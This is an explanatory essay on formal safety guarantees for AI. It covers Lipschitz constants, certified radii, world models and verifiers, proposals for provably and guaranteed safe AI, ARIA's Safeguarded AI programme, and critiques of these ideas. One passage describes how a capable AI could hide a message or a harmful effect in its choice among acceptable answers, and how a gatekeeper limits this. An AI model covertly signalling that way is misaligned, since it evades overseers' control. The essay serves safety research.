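# Can Lipschitz constants and other numerical bounds make formal safety guarantees for AI practical?

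## What is a formal guarantee, and why does it need a Lipschitz constant?

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement in every case the statement covers. The idea is about as old as programming. In his 1949 paper *Checking a Large Routine*, Alan Turing proved that a small program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Some AI researchers now want proofs of this kind for AI systems, ideally before a system's outputs take effect.

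Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of coefficients learned from data. A network is a program, so in principle one can prove things about it. But proving a program fully correct requires an exact definition of what it should compute. Turing had a mathematical definition of "factorial" for his program, but nobody has one for "picture of a cat". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic goal for networks. People can instead choose a desirable property that they can define exactly, and try to prove that the network has it.

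### Testing some inputs, proving something about all of them

A specification is an exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Part of a lift's specification might be that the motor is off whenever the doors are open. Albarghouthi's specifications for networks also have two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. One of his examples uses a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network must give the same label to the original and to every image in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 0.1.

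Testing every small change to an image is infeasible. Even if each of the 784 pixels may only keep its value or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 255 steps, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Testing a random sample can miss adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such alterations are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large. A million random changes may leave the label the same even though a deliberate search finds one that flips it. They conclude that tests on known cases give no information about untested ones. This is right for the worst case, and many defences have held up only until somebody improved the attack. But it is too strong for random failures, because a large sample does bound the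 failure rate.

A verifier is a procedure that proves that a specification holds, or bounds the probability that it does. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. For example, a kitchen that labels dishes "nut-free" is sound if no labeled dish contains nuts, even if some nut-free dishes go unlabeled. It is complete if it can determine whether any given dish on the menu contains nuts. A kitchen that never labels anything is also sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. It is harder to be sound and still reach a proof often enough to be useful.

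Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed by overapproximating, using a description that includes every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. This is like measuring the box a sofa came in to find out whether the sofa will go through a door. If the box fits, so does the sofa, but if the box doesn't fit, the sofa still might.

Albarghouthi gives the example of a toy network that adds an input x to −x, so its output is always 0. A verifier based on interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For x between 0 and 1, it puts −x between −1 and 0 and the sum between −1 and 1, because it ignores the relationship between x and −x. These bounds are sound, and they are tight enough to prove that the output is below 2, but not that it is below 0.5, even though both are true.

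In that second case the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to rule out the outcome of concern. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on what it is used to prove. The same interval from −1 to 1 is too loose to show that a limit of 0.5 holds, but tight enough for a limit of 2.

### The Lipschitz constant

A proof about infinitely many inputs needs some fact that connects the inputs nobody has tried to the inputs somebody has. The simplest such fact is a limit on how fast the output can change. It carries the name of the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). For a function f of one variable the condition is

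|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y,

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which it holds. The function 3x + 1 has L = 3. A speed limit works the same way: a car that never exceeds 100 km/h will be at most 50 km away in half an hour, whatever route it takes.

Suppose that f(4) = 5, that the specification requires f to stay below 6, and that f has Lipschitz constant L = 2. Then f stays below 6 at every point less than 0.5 away from 4. Without L, the evaluation would show only that f meets the specification at x = 4. A guarantee that covers a whole region needs some bound on how far the output can move. Interval arithmetic doesn't use an explicit L, but it also computes a bound of this kind.

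A network takes in many numbers and returns many, so "change" has to mean the length of a vector:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, which is one of several rules for measuring length. The Euclidean norm gives the straight-line distance between two points, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The maximum norm gives the largest difference in any single entry. Between (1, 2) and (2, 4), the Euclidean distance is √5, about 2.24, and the maximum-norm distance is 2.

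With hundreds of inputs, the choice of norm matters a lot. Turning one black pixel white moves an image by 1 in either norm. But the images within 1 of any image in the maximum norm include the all-black and all-white images, which a network should not both classify as a 7. Within 1 in the Euclidean norm, only a few pixels can change by much. A change of size ε in each of d inputs has Euclidean length √d · ε, which is 28ε for 784 pixels.

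The choice of norm can decide which of two methods looks better. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved stability within a Euclidean distance of 1.02 for the median test image of a small classifier. That implies a guarantee of only 0.036 in the maximum norm. Kolter and Wong had used the same network design and reported a guarantee of 0.1 in the maximum norm for more than 94 per cent of images, which implies only 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. Each method gives a much larger guarantee than the other in its own norm, so a figure for L or for a guaranteed distance means little without the norm.

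A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated region. The function x² has a local constant of 2 between 0 and 1 and of 20 between 0 and 10, but it has no global constant because it keeps getting steeper. A local constant is never larger than the global one, so it can give stronger guarantees, but each region needs its own bound and the guarantee holds only within that region. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the global constant because they judged the local one too hard to compute for large networks. Their guarantee is still valid, but the guaranteed distance is smaller.

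### From margin to certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. L applies to these scores, which change continuously. No L can bound the label, because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary. The calculation also uses the margin, which measures how far the system is from violating the requirement at a given point. Here the margin is the gap M between the two highest scores.

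Let F(x) be the vector of scores, with Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, and let δ be a change to the input. Write a for the resulting change in the winning score and b for the change in the score of some rival class. Both are entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), so

a² + b² ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

The winner's lead over this rival changes by a − b. For any two numbers, (a − b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and therefore

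|a − b| ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

In other words, the difference of two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L. Every rival starts at least M behind, so none can catch up as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is smaller than M. The label stays the same for every change shorter than

R = M / (√2 · L).

This R is a certified radius, a size of input change within which the output provably stays acceptable. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. The two scores cannot both move by the full L · ‖δ‖, because that bounds the Euclidean length of their combined change. In the maximum norm they can both move that far, so the factor becomes 2. *Lipschitz Bounds and Curvature-Based Verification*, an online guide, omits the factor and divides the margin by L alone, which makes the Euclidean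 radius 41 per cent too large and a certificate based on it unsound.

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so this certificate covers a change of up to 36 steps in one pixel, or of one step in all 784 pixels of the handwritten digit at once.

If L = 1,000,000, the radius is about 0.0000014. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, one step in one pixel, is about 2,800 times larger. The certified region therefore contains only one image that a file can hold, the one already run through the network. The theorem is true, but for stored images it adds nothing to that single test. With a margin of 2, this happens whenever L exceeds about 360. A figure of a million is realistic, because the bound on L that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' constants, and ten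 layers with a constant of 4 each give more than a million.

According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, earlier work based on global constants had certified only distances far below one brightness step, even for small networks. Their own tighter bound gave an ordinarily trained network a median radius of 0.012, enough to cover a change of one step in each of about nine pixels. The attacks they ran on that network needed a median change of 0.97. A typical image becomes vulnerable at some distance between 0.012 and 0.97, and the certificate cannot narrow that range. The certifier usually has only an upper bound on L, and needs at least that, because an underestimate inflates the radius and creates false security, as Brau and colleagues warn. An overestimate only shrinks the radius.

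A label with a large margin can still change within a short distance if L is large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small photograph. A standard network, a ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, which implies an L of at least about 100. The other network, built to have L = 1, certifies a radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, yet its label is safe over more than three times the distance.

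Such a certificate establishes stability, so if the network is confidently wrong about an image, it is guaranteed to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which its classification is proven stable within a stated radius. The proof covers every change within that radius of each of those test images, but generalising from the test images to other images still relies on sampling, as in ordinary testing.

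None of this is special to images. If a robot arm must stay below a certain speed, the margin is the distance to the limit, and dividing it by the controller's Lipschitz constant gives a safe range of sensor error. Whether a guarantee is worth having, for a classifier or for something much more ambitious, comes down to a handful of quantities:

- The Lipschitz constant, or rather the best upper bound on it that anyone can compute. Ten times the bound means a tenth of the radius.
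- The margin, always in relation to L. Multiplying all scores by ten raises both tenfold and leaves the radius where it was.
- The input dimension. A Euclidean radius of 0.14 allows every pixel of a 784-pixel digit to move by 0.005, but for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs the figure is 0.0004, under a tenth of a brightness step. Covering a whole input space is far worse: if one certificate spans a tenth of the range of each input, d inputs take 10^d certificates.
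- The time horizon. A system that acts repeatedly needs a world model, a mathematical description of how its outputs affect its surroundings, and the errors in that model can compound. An error that doubles at every step is about a thousand times larger after ten.
- The tolerated failure probability, where the proof bounds the chance of failure and does not exclude it. One failure in a million decisions sounds strict, but at a thousand decisions a day it means one failure every three years or so.
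- The computing cost. Once L is known, a certificate costs a single run of the network. A complete verifier may need time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

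## Which proposals for provably safe AI depend on numerical bounds, and where?

Researchers who want proofs of safety for advanced AI want to prove things about different objects. Some want a proof about a neural network's weights, which are its learned coefficients. Others want to replace the network with ordinary software and prove things about that, or to keep the network and check each of its answers. This choice determines which numerical bounds the proof needs. A proof about weights has to bound how fast the network's output can change. A proof about a single answer doesn't need that bound, but if the answer has effects in the physical world, the proof needs a bound on how wrong its description of that world can be.

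### A proof about the network that acts

The open agency architecture requires more of a neural network than the other plans do. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed it in late 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI systems would first build a world model that covers much of human science and that experts can still understand. An AI would then learn a policy by trial and error inside that model. The policy is a neural network that chooses what the system does next based on what it has observed. Before deployment, a verifier would have to prove that the policy meets the specification in the world model.

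davidad made the plan conditional on several hypotheses. One of them, the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, is that people could learn to train policies for which a verifier can establish high-confidence bounds on performance, and could do so soon enough to matter. Other AI systems could help the verifier search for a proof, but they could only change how long it takes, not whether its answer is right. In a comment under the post he added that the checker works on the whole network, including the parts that no human can interpret, so whatever it proves is true of the actual network.

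This design needs the same kind of bound that certifies an image classifier, because sensor readings vary slightly and the proof has to cover every reading the policy might receive. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Lipschitz verification* that a network's global Lipschitz constant can't easily be read from its parameters, so someone has to compute a bound. Dalrymple's preferred method was branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the possible cases into regions, bounds the outcome in each, and splits a region again wherever the bound is too loose. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie reported that verifiers had gone from handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But a neuron count means little unless we also know which property was proved and how large the region was.

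It is unclear how large the policy network would have to be. Kolly and Segerie expected the top-level policy to function almost like an AGI, an AI with general abilities at the human level. Dalrymple wanted it to work at a high level of abstraction, which would keep the computation manageable, and to hand tasks that involve a lot of perception to narrower policies. The plan depends on verifying a capable network, which is hard to do.

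The specification can also depend on numerical bounds. Dalrymple hoped to find a set of measurable features of the future such that keeping them all near zero implies a high probability that humanity survives. Kolly and Segerie give his example of how a crude limit can be enough. You can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music. For human survival, "near zero" and "high probability" don't have figures yet.

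The world model also depends on numerical bounds. Dalrymple wanted it to overapproximate the world with a set of probability distributions, because nobody knows the right one, and the policy would have to meet the safety requirement under the worst of them. A set that is too small may leave out the real world, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it, while a set that is too large makes the guarantee vacuous. For example, if the probability of a chemical spill ranges from 0.1 to 5 per cent across the set, a verifier can't prove that it is below 1 per cent, even if the true figure is 0.1 per cent.

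### A proof about software and hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted to keep neural networks out of the final product. Their proposal relies mainly on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and the computer checks the proof. AI would discover useful algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, and secure hardware would run only code of this kind.

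They expected deployed programs of this kind generally not to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They argued that networks are good at learning because a computer can improve the weights in small steps, but that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary software should be able to run it just as well. The algorithm must first be extracted, either by asking an AI to write it down or by using interpretability tools on the trained network, but if that works, there is no need for the network's Lipschitz constant.

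The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on how clever or dishonest the AI that found the proof was.

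Many of Tegmark and Omohundro's specifications don't involve a continuous quantity. A program either satisfies "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" or doesn't, so there is no margin to measure. Numerical bounds matter for physical devices such as locks, motors and DNA synthesisers, which are not programs but can be approximated as computations. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's open challenges is to bound the errors in that approximation and translate them into bounds on behaviour. Another is to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. They give no figures for either requirement.

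### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a later and broader proposal that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, defines a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and overapproximate those effects where feasible. The specification should ideally come from public deliberation about the risks. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee.

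Each component has a scale of ambition. For world models, level 0 is having no model. Higher levels include a black-box simulator learned from data, then models that experts have audited, and at level 4, models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. An AI can use several levels at once, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

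The scale for verifiers has eleven levels:

- Level 0: no quantitative guarantee.
- Levels 1 to 3: tests, which progress from ad hoc ones to standard sets and then to templates that a computer fills in at random.
- Levels 4 and 5: fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating inputs to make the system fail. At level 5 the tool also looks at the system's internal states.
- Levels 6 and 7: methods that would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever.
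- Level 8: the same, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered when they stop.
- Level 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes a formal proof that the probability is zero.
- Level 10: the same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8, 9 or 10 for a strong guarantee. Level 8 differs from level 7 in providing a numerical bound. Without one, a level 7 method could run for a year without anyone knowing how much it had covered.

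The scale underrates plain random testing a little, since testing also yields a number. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence is only 63 per cent, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million without a failure. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a change is human drivers becoming more aggressive once they are used to automated cars.

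### Weights or outputs?

Under the 2024 definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier can establish that "the AI (or the AI's output)" satisfies the specification, and the AI itself may remain uninterpretable. A proof about the AI would have to cover every answer it could ever give, while a proof about its output covers only the answer it has just given.

Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, narrowed the scope of the guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach, had argued that model weights are completely intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agreed, but said the guarantees concern the formal world model, not large AI models. The world model might contain small neural networks, but none close in size to the models people worry about. A typical guarantee would be that some component has at most a 1 per cent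 chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro agreed that interval methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. He proposed instead that the AI could do any computations but would have to supply a proof with each solution. A component called a gatekeeper would check the proof and block the solution if the proof failed.

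A short calculation shows what this saves. Let s be the state of the surroundings, a an action, and f(s, a) the next state according to the world model. Suppose that f changes by at most L_s per unit of change in the state and L_a per unit of change in the action, and that a policy π has Lipschitz constant L_π. Two nearby states s and s′ then lead to next states that differ by

‖f(s, π(s)) − f(s′, π(s′))‖ ≤ (L_s + L_a · L_π) · ‖s − s′‖.

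With a single fixed action, the second term is zero and only L_s remains. If L_s = 1, L_a = 0.1 and L_π = 1,000, and the sensors locate the current state to within 0.01, a proof about the policy can bound the next state only to within about 1, while a proof about one action can bound it to within 0.01. The gatekeeper has to repeat its check for every new action, but each check has to cover a much smaller range of possible next states.

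Verifying an AI's output still requires a numerical bound if the output is a system that responds to inputs. For example, an AI might design a neural controller for a power station and submit it for approval. The gatekeeper then needs a bound on the controller's sensitivity, but not on that of the much larger model that designed it. Verifying outputs therefore often means verifying the weights of a small network, which is much more feasible than verifying those of a large one.

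Whether a check on outputs needs numerical bounds depends on the specification. Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Comparing a sequence with a list is exact, so this check needs no bounds. The specification is much less ambitious than the one Tegmark and Omohundro described in 2023, which was that AI for biochemical design should make only designs that are provably safe for humans.

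Ammann sketches an intermediate check. A computer would pair every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the virus could enter the cells. This would reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts as a consequence of overapproximation. Her check needs a bound on the model's error. If the model can underestimate how strongly two proteins bind, the cut-off has to be stricter by at least the largest possible underestimate, so the synthesiser will reject more harmless sequences.

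Ammann's gatekeeper also limits how much information the AI can convey through its answers. A capable AI could hide a message, or a harmful effect, in its choice among several acceptable solutions. If 1,024 solutions would all pass, that choice can convey ten bits of information. Ammann proposes proving that the solution is unique as well as correct, so that the AI can only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. She would allow a looser limit where uniqueness is too hard to prove. The total information conveyed also depends on how often people use the system. At one bit each, a thousand responses could carry 125 characters of text.

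### Model error and length of deployment

A proof about a world model says something about the real world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system meets the specification for n steps in the model. Then it should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

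(1 − ε)^n.

This assumes that the errors at different steps are independent, or at least that ε holds regardless of what happened at earlier steps. They don't give a value for ε.

The value of ε matters because n can be very large. Kolly and Segerie suggest that a narrow policy might run for a minute before it has to stop, and the top-level policy for a week. davidad had mentioned "some number of decades" for the top-level policy. If a system takes one step a minute, a week has 10,080 steps. For a 99 per cent guarantee, ε must be at most about one in a million over that week, or one in 500 million over a decade. Ammann recommends shorter deployments with a backup controller, which make the requirement easier to meet, but the guarantee still depends on ε.

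### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It has run since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

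The programme has changed a lot since then. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected AI to gain many of the needed abilities without that team.

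In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for projects that control physical systems, though earlier projects of that kind will continue to their scheduled end. Its demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, and is taking applications for a further round until 31 October 2026.

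This moves the demonstrations away from the systems that most need numerical bounds. An electricity grid has continuous states and uncertain demand, while much of a firewall's specification consists of yes-or-no statements about a program. The choice is sensible if the aim is to have something working by 2027, but success in cybersecurity would be little evidence about whether anyone can get useful bounds for a grid.

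The theory behind the programme still includes such systems. Ammann wants to express specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. For systems with neural controllers, she is hopeful about certificate functions. These are functions of the system's state, and proving that they have certain properties shows that the system is safe or stable. For example, a barrier function can be negative wherever the system starts and positive wherever it is unsafe. The system stays safe if we can prove that it never moves from a state where the function is negative to one where it is positive.

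Such a condition must hold at every state, not only at those a computer has tested, and a Lipschitz constant L is one way to cover the gaps. Suppose a quantity must stay below 0 and is at most −0.2 at every tested state. If every state is within 0.01 of a tested one, the condition holds everywhere as long as L is below 20. If L is 1,000, the tested states have to be 50 times closer together. With six state variables, that requires about 16 billion times as many tested states.

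The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What the proof covers | Bounds it needs | Figures from its authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad's open agency architecture | The weights of a policy network, within a world model | The network's worst-case behaviour; the probability of a violation; the length of deployment | Rough time limits only, from a minute to decades |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems | Software and hardware, generally without neural networks | The error in treating hardware as computation; the probability of undesirable outcomes | None |
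| Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI | An AI system or its output, within a world model | The model's error per step; the number of steps; the probability of harm | A formula without values |
| Guaranteed safe AI as Ammann explains it | Outputs, within a world model, but not the weights of large models | The probability of harm; the information in each answer | 1 per cent, as an illustration; one bit per answer |
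| Omohundro's gatekeeper | One output at a time, by means of the proof that comes with it | None for a list of approved outputs; otherwise it depends on the specification | None |
| Safeguarded AI as of 2026 | Software and hardware first, physical control systems later | For control systems, the probability of harm and the bounds behind a certificate function | None |

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reason for not giving a figure for the tolerated probability of harm, because they want society to decide how much risk is acceptable. But deliberation can't settle ε, which somebody has to measure or prove a bound on. If the best available bound is one in a thousand per minute, their formula guarantees a safe week with a probability of only 0.004 per cent, which is too low for any tolerance the public might choose.

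## What do arguments without numbers leave out?

People have debated these proposals since 2023, mostly in talks, online posts and comments. They disagree about whether anyone can get useful guarantees for powerful AI. Most of their arguments depend on quantities that would settle the matter, such as the length of a proof or the share of harmless cases that a check would reject, but they seldom estimate these quantities.

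### A proof exists, but how long is it?

Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that provably safe systems would soon be technically feasible, and that such systems are the only path that guarantees a safe, controlled AGI. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

Omohundro later defended the approach by appealing to Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem. He takes the theorem to mean that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof.

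In first-order logic, a standard language for axioms, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a finite proof only for statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A property can hold for the real system but fail in another structure that satisfies the same axioms, and then the axioms can't prove it. For example, a program could search through everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic and stop only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem those axioms can't prove this. Such cases are rare in engineering, so this limit matters less than the length of the proof.

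No computable formula based on a statement's length can set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could write out every proof up to that limit and so decide whether any statement follows from the axioms. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this. A proof can therefore exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be large, so he wants engineers to design systems that are easy to verify.

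Omohundro's better argument uses the de Bruijn factor, the ratio between the size of a formal proof and the size of the informal argument behind it, which he puts at between 4 and 10. A programmer who has a correct reason to think some code is secure should therefore need only a modest amount of extra work to prove it. This is plausible for ordinary software. But nobody has an informal argument for why a large trained network behaves well, so the factor can't be used to estimate the size of a formal proof.

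A commenter with experience of chip design reported that it took 7.5 hours of computing to prove that a circuit designed for verification correctly divides double-precision numbers. The two inputs have 64 bits each, so there are about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs, far too many to test. The commenter added that engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip and still rely on simulation for the whole.

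A proof also depends on whether its axioms describe the world. Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Even if Carroll is right, engineers verify a power station using simplified models rather than the physics of elementary particles, so a proof needs a bound on the error of each simplification.

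Omohundro gives a good example of what happens without a numerical bound. In a Rowhammer attack, someone accesses certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip. A proof that treats memory as perfect zeros and ones may be valid and still not cover this attack, because the model leaves out how many accesses a cell's neighbours can withstand.

### Exact simulation and sound bounds

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique in 2024, and Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* partly to answer it. Dickson expects formal verification to run into five limitations in the near term:

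- Nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only about rough approximations over short periods.
- Most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern are too hard to model formally.
- Detailed enough data about initial conditions will not be available.
- AI will not help much with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
- Proofs about physical machines will need continual inspections, to make sure that the machine is the one in the proof.

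Dickson gives figures for several of these. On the first, he describes how engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered bugs in the code, but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. A proof can remove at most the share of the risk that lies inside its model, and that share would be much higher for a login system than for a spacecraft.

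Dickson also says that no engineered system in the physical world has a formal guarantee of the kind proponents want. A commenter offered a counterexample, ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that researchers partly verified in 2015. But the verification assumes that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults, so its value depends on how often those assumptions fail.

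Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. Even if human cells were as simple as that one, simulating a body for one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation. He also notes that in 2024, scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

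These figures show that exact simulation is hopeless, and Ammann agrees. But they don't measure the cost of a sound bound, which can be far lower. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. Let m be the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. Without friction, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Neither term can be negative, so at every future time

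|x| ≤ √(2E/k).

If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. Proving this takes no simulation, and the only initial condition it needs is an upper limit on the energy. So Dickson's third limitation doesn't apply where someone can find a quantity like the energy.

The energy is a certificate function here. A commenter replied that such neat simplifications are highly unlikely for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Neither he nor Omohundro offered evidence about how complex a system can be before people stop finding these simplifications.

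Ammann answers that a sound overapproximation is enough. She would check viral proteins against the proteins on human cells by simulating a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. She grants that binding strength alone would flag many useful drugs as well as dangerous sequences, so she would block only sequences for which nobody can make a neutralising antibody.

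She doesn't estimate how many harmless sequences her check would flag, though this decides whether a laboratory could use it. Suppose that a virus has 30 proteins and that human cells carry 3,000 kinds of protein on their surfaces. That makes 90,000 pairs, and one false alarm is enough to flag the virus. If each pair gives a false alarm with probability q, independently of the others, a harmless virus passes with probability

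(1 − q)^90,000.

If q is one in 10,000, only about one harmless virus in 8,000 passes. For 90 per cent to pass, q has to be about one in 850,000. In practice, false alarms would tend to occur together, which makes the requirement less strict, but a model of protein binding would still have to be extremely accurate. The check is also sound only for harm that begins when a virus enters a human cell, so it would pass a virus that destroys wheat.

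### How loose can a bound be?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticized the proposals on different grounds. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on random inputs. But he considers even the weights of small models, with a few billion parameters, intractable. In a comment on Ammann's post, he went further and called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible.

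Whether Hatfield-Dodds is right depends on how wide the tightest feasible overapproximation is compared with the margin, and how quickly that width grows with the size of the system. Neither he nor Ammann gives a width for any system. His claim is much more plausible for a network with billions of parameters than for an electricity grid, which is one of the applications Ammann has in mind. He says he would love to see a demonstration project, which would be better evidence than either of them has offered.

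He objects to the DNA proposal on the grounds that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Although he gives a number, it isn't an estimate. The objection is a fair response to what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's later version, in which the machine compares a sequence with an approved list.

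Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This is a mistake, because the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved a bound on the model's error. A monitor could detect when the ball departs from the prediction and hand over to a backup controller. That helps only if the backup takes over before the harm occurs, so it needs bounds on how long the handover takes and how soon the harm could occur.

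The dispute over how much AI will help has produced more figures. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write code together with a proof, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language made for verification, but only 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These results are impressive, but they don't measure progress on world models or specifications, which were the subject of Dickson's doubts. He had already granted that AI would help to find proofs.

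Hatfield-Dodds has a different doubt, that verified software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The relevant quantity is the share of useful work that verified systems could do. Tegmark conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. Ammann considers her approach unsuitable for chatbots but a good fit for managing grids, supply chains and research processes. When a commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover, nobody gave a figure.

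### Does half a guarantee cost half as much?

Dickson wrote that proponents want proofs of a 0 per cent failure rate. A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that only guarantees close to 100 per cent are interesting for the threats that matter. He added that a 50 per cent guarantee would probably need almost as much modelling, because both would need very detailed simulations, but said he was open to counterexamples. Ammann called the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy.

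Whether Dickson is right depends on how the effort divides between building a model and gaining confidence with it. The second part is easy to calculate for random testing. Five trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below 50 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

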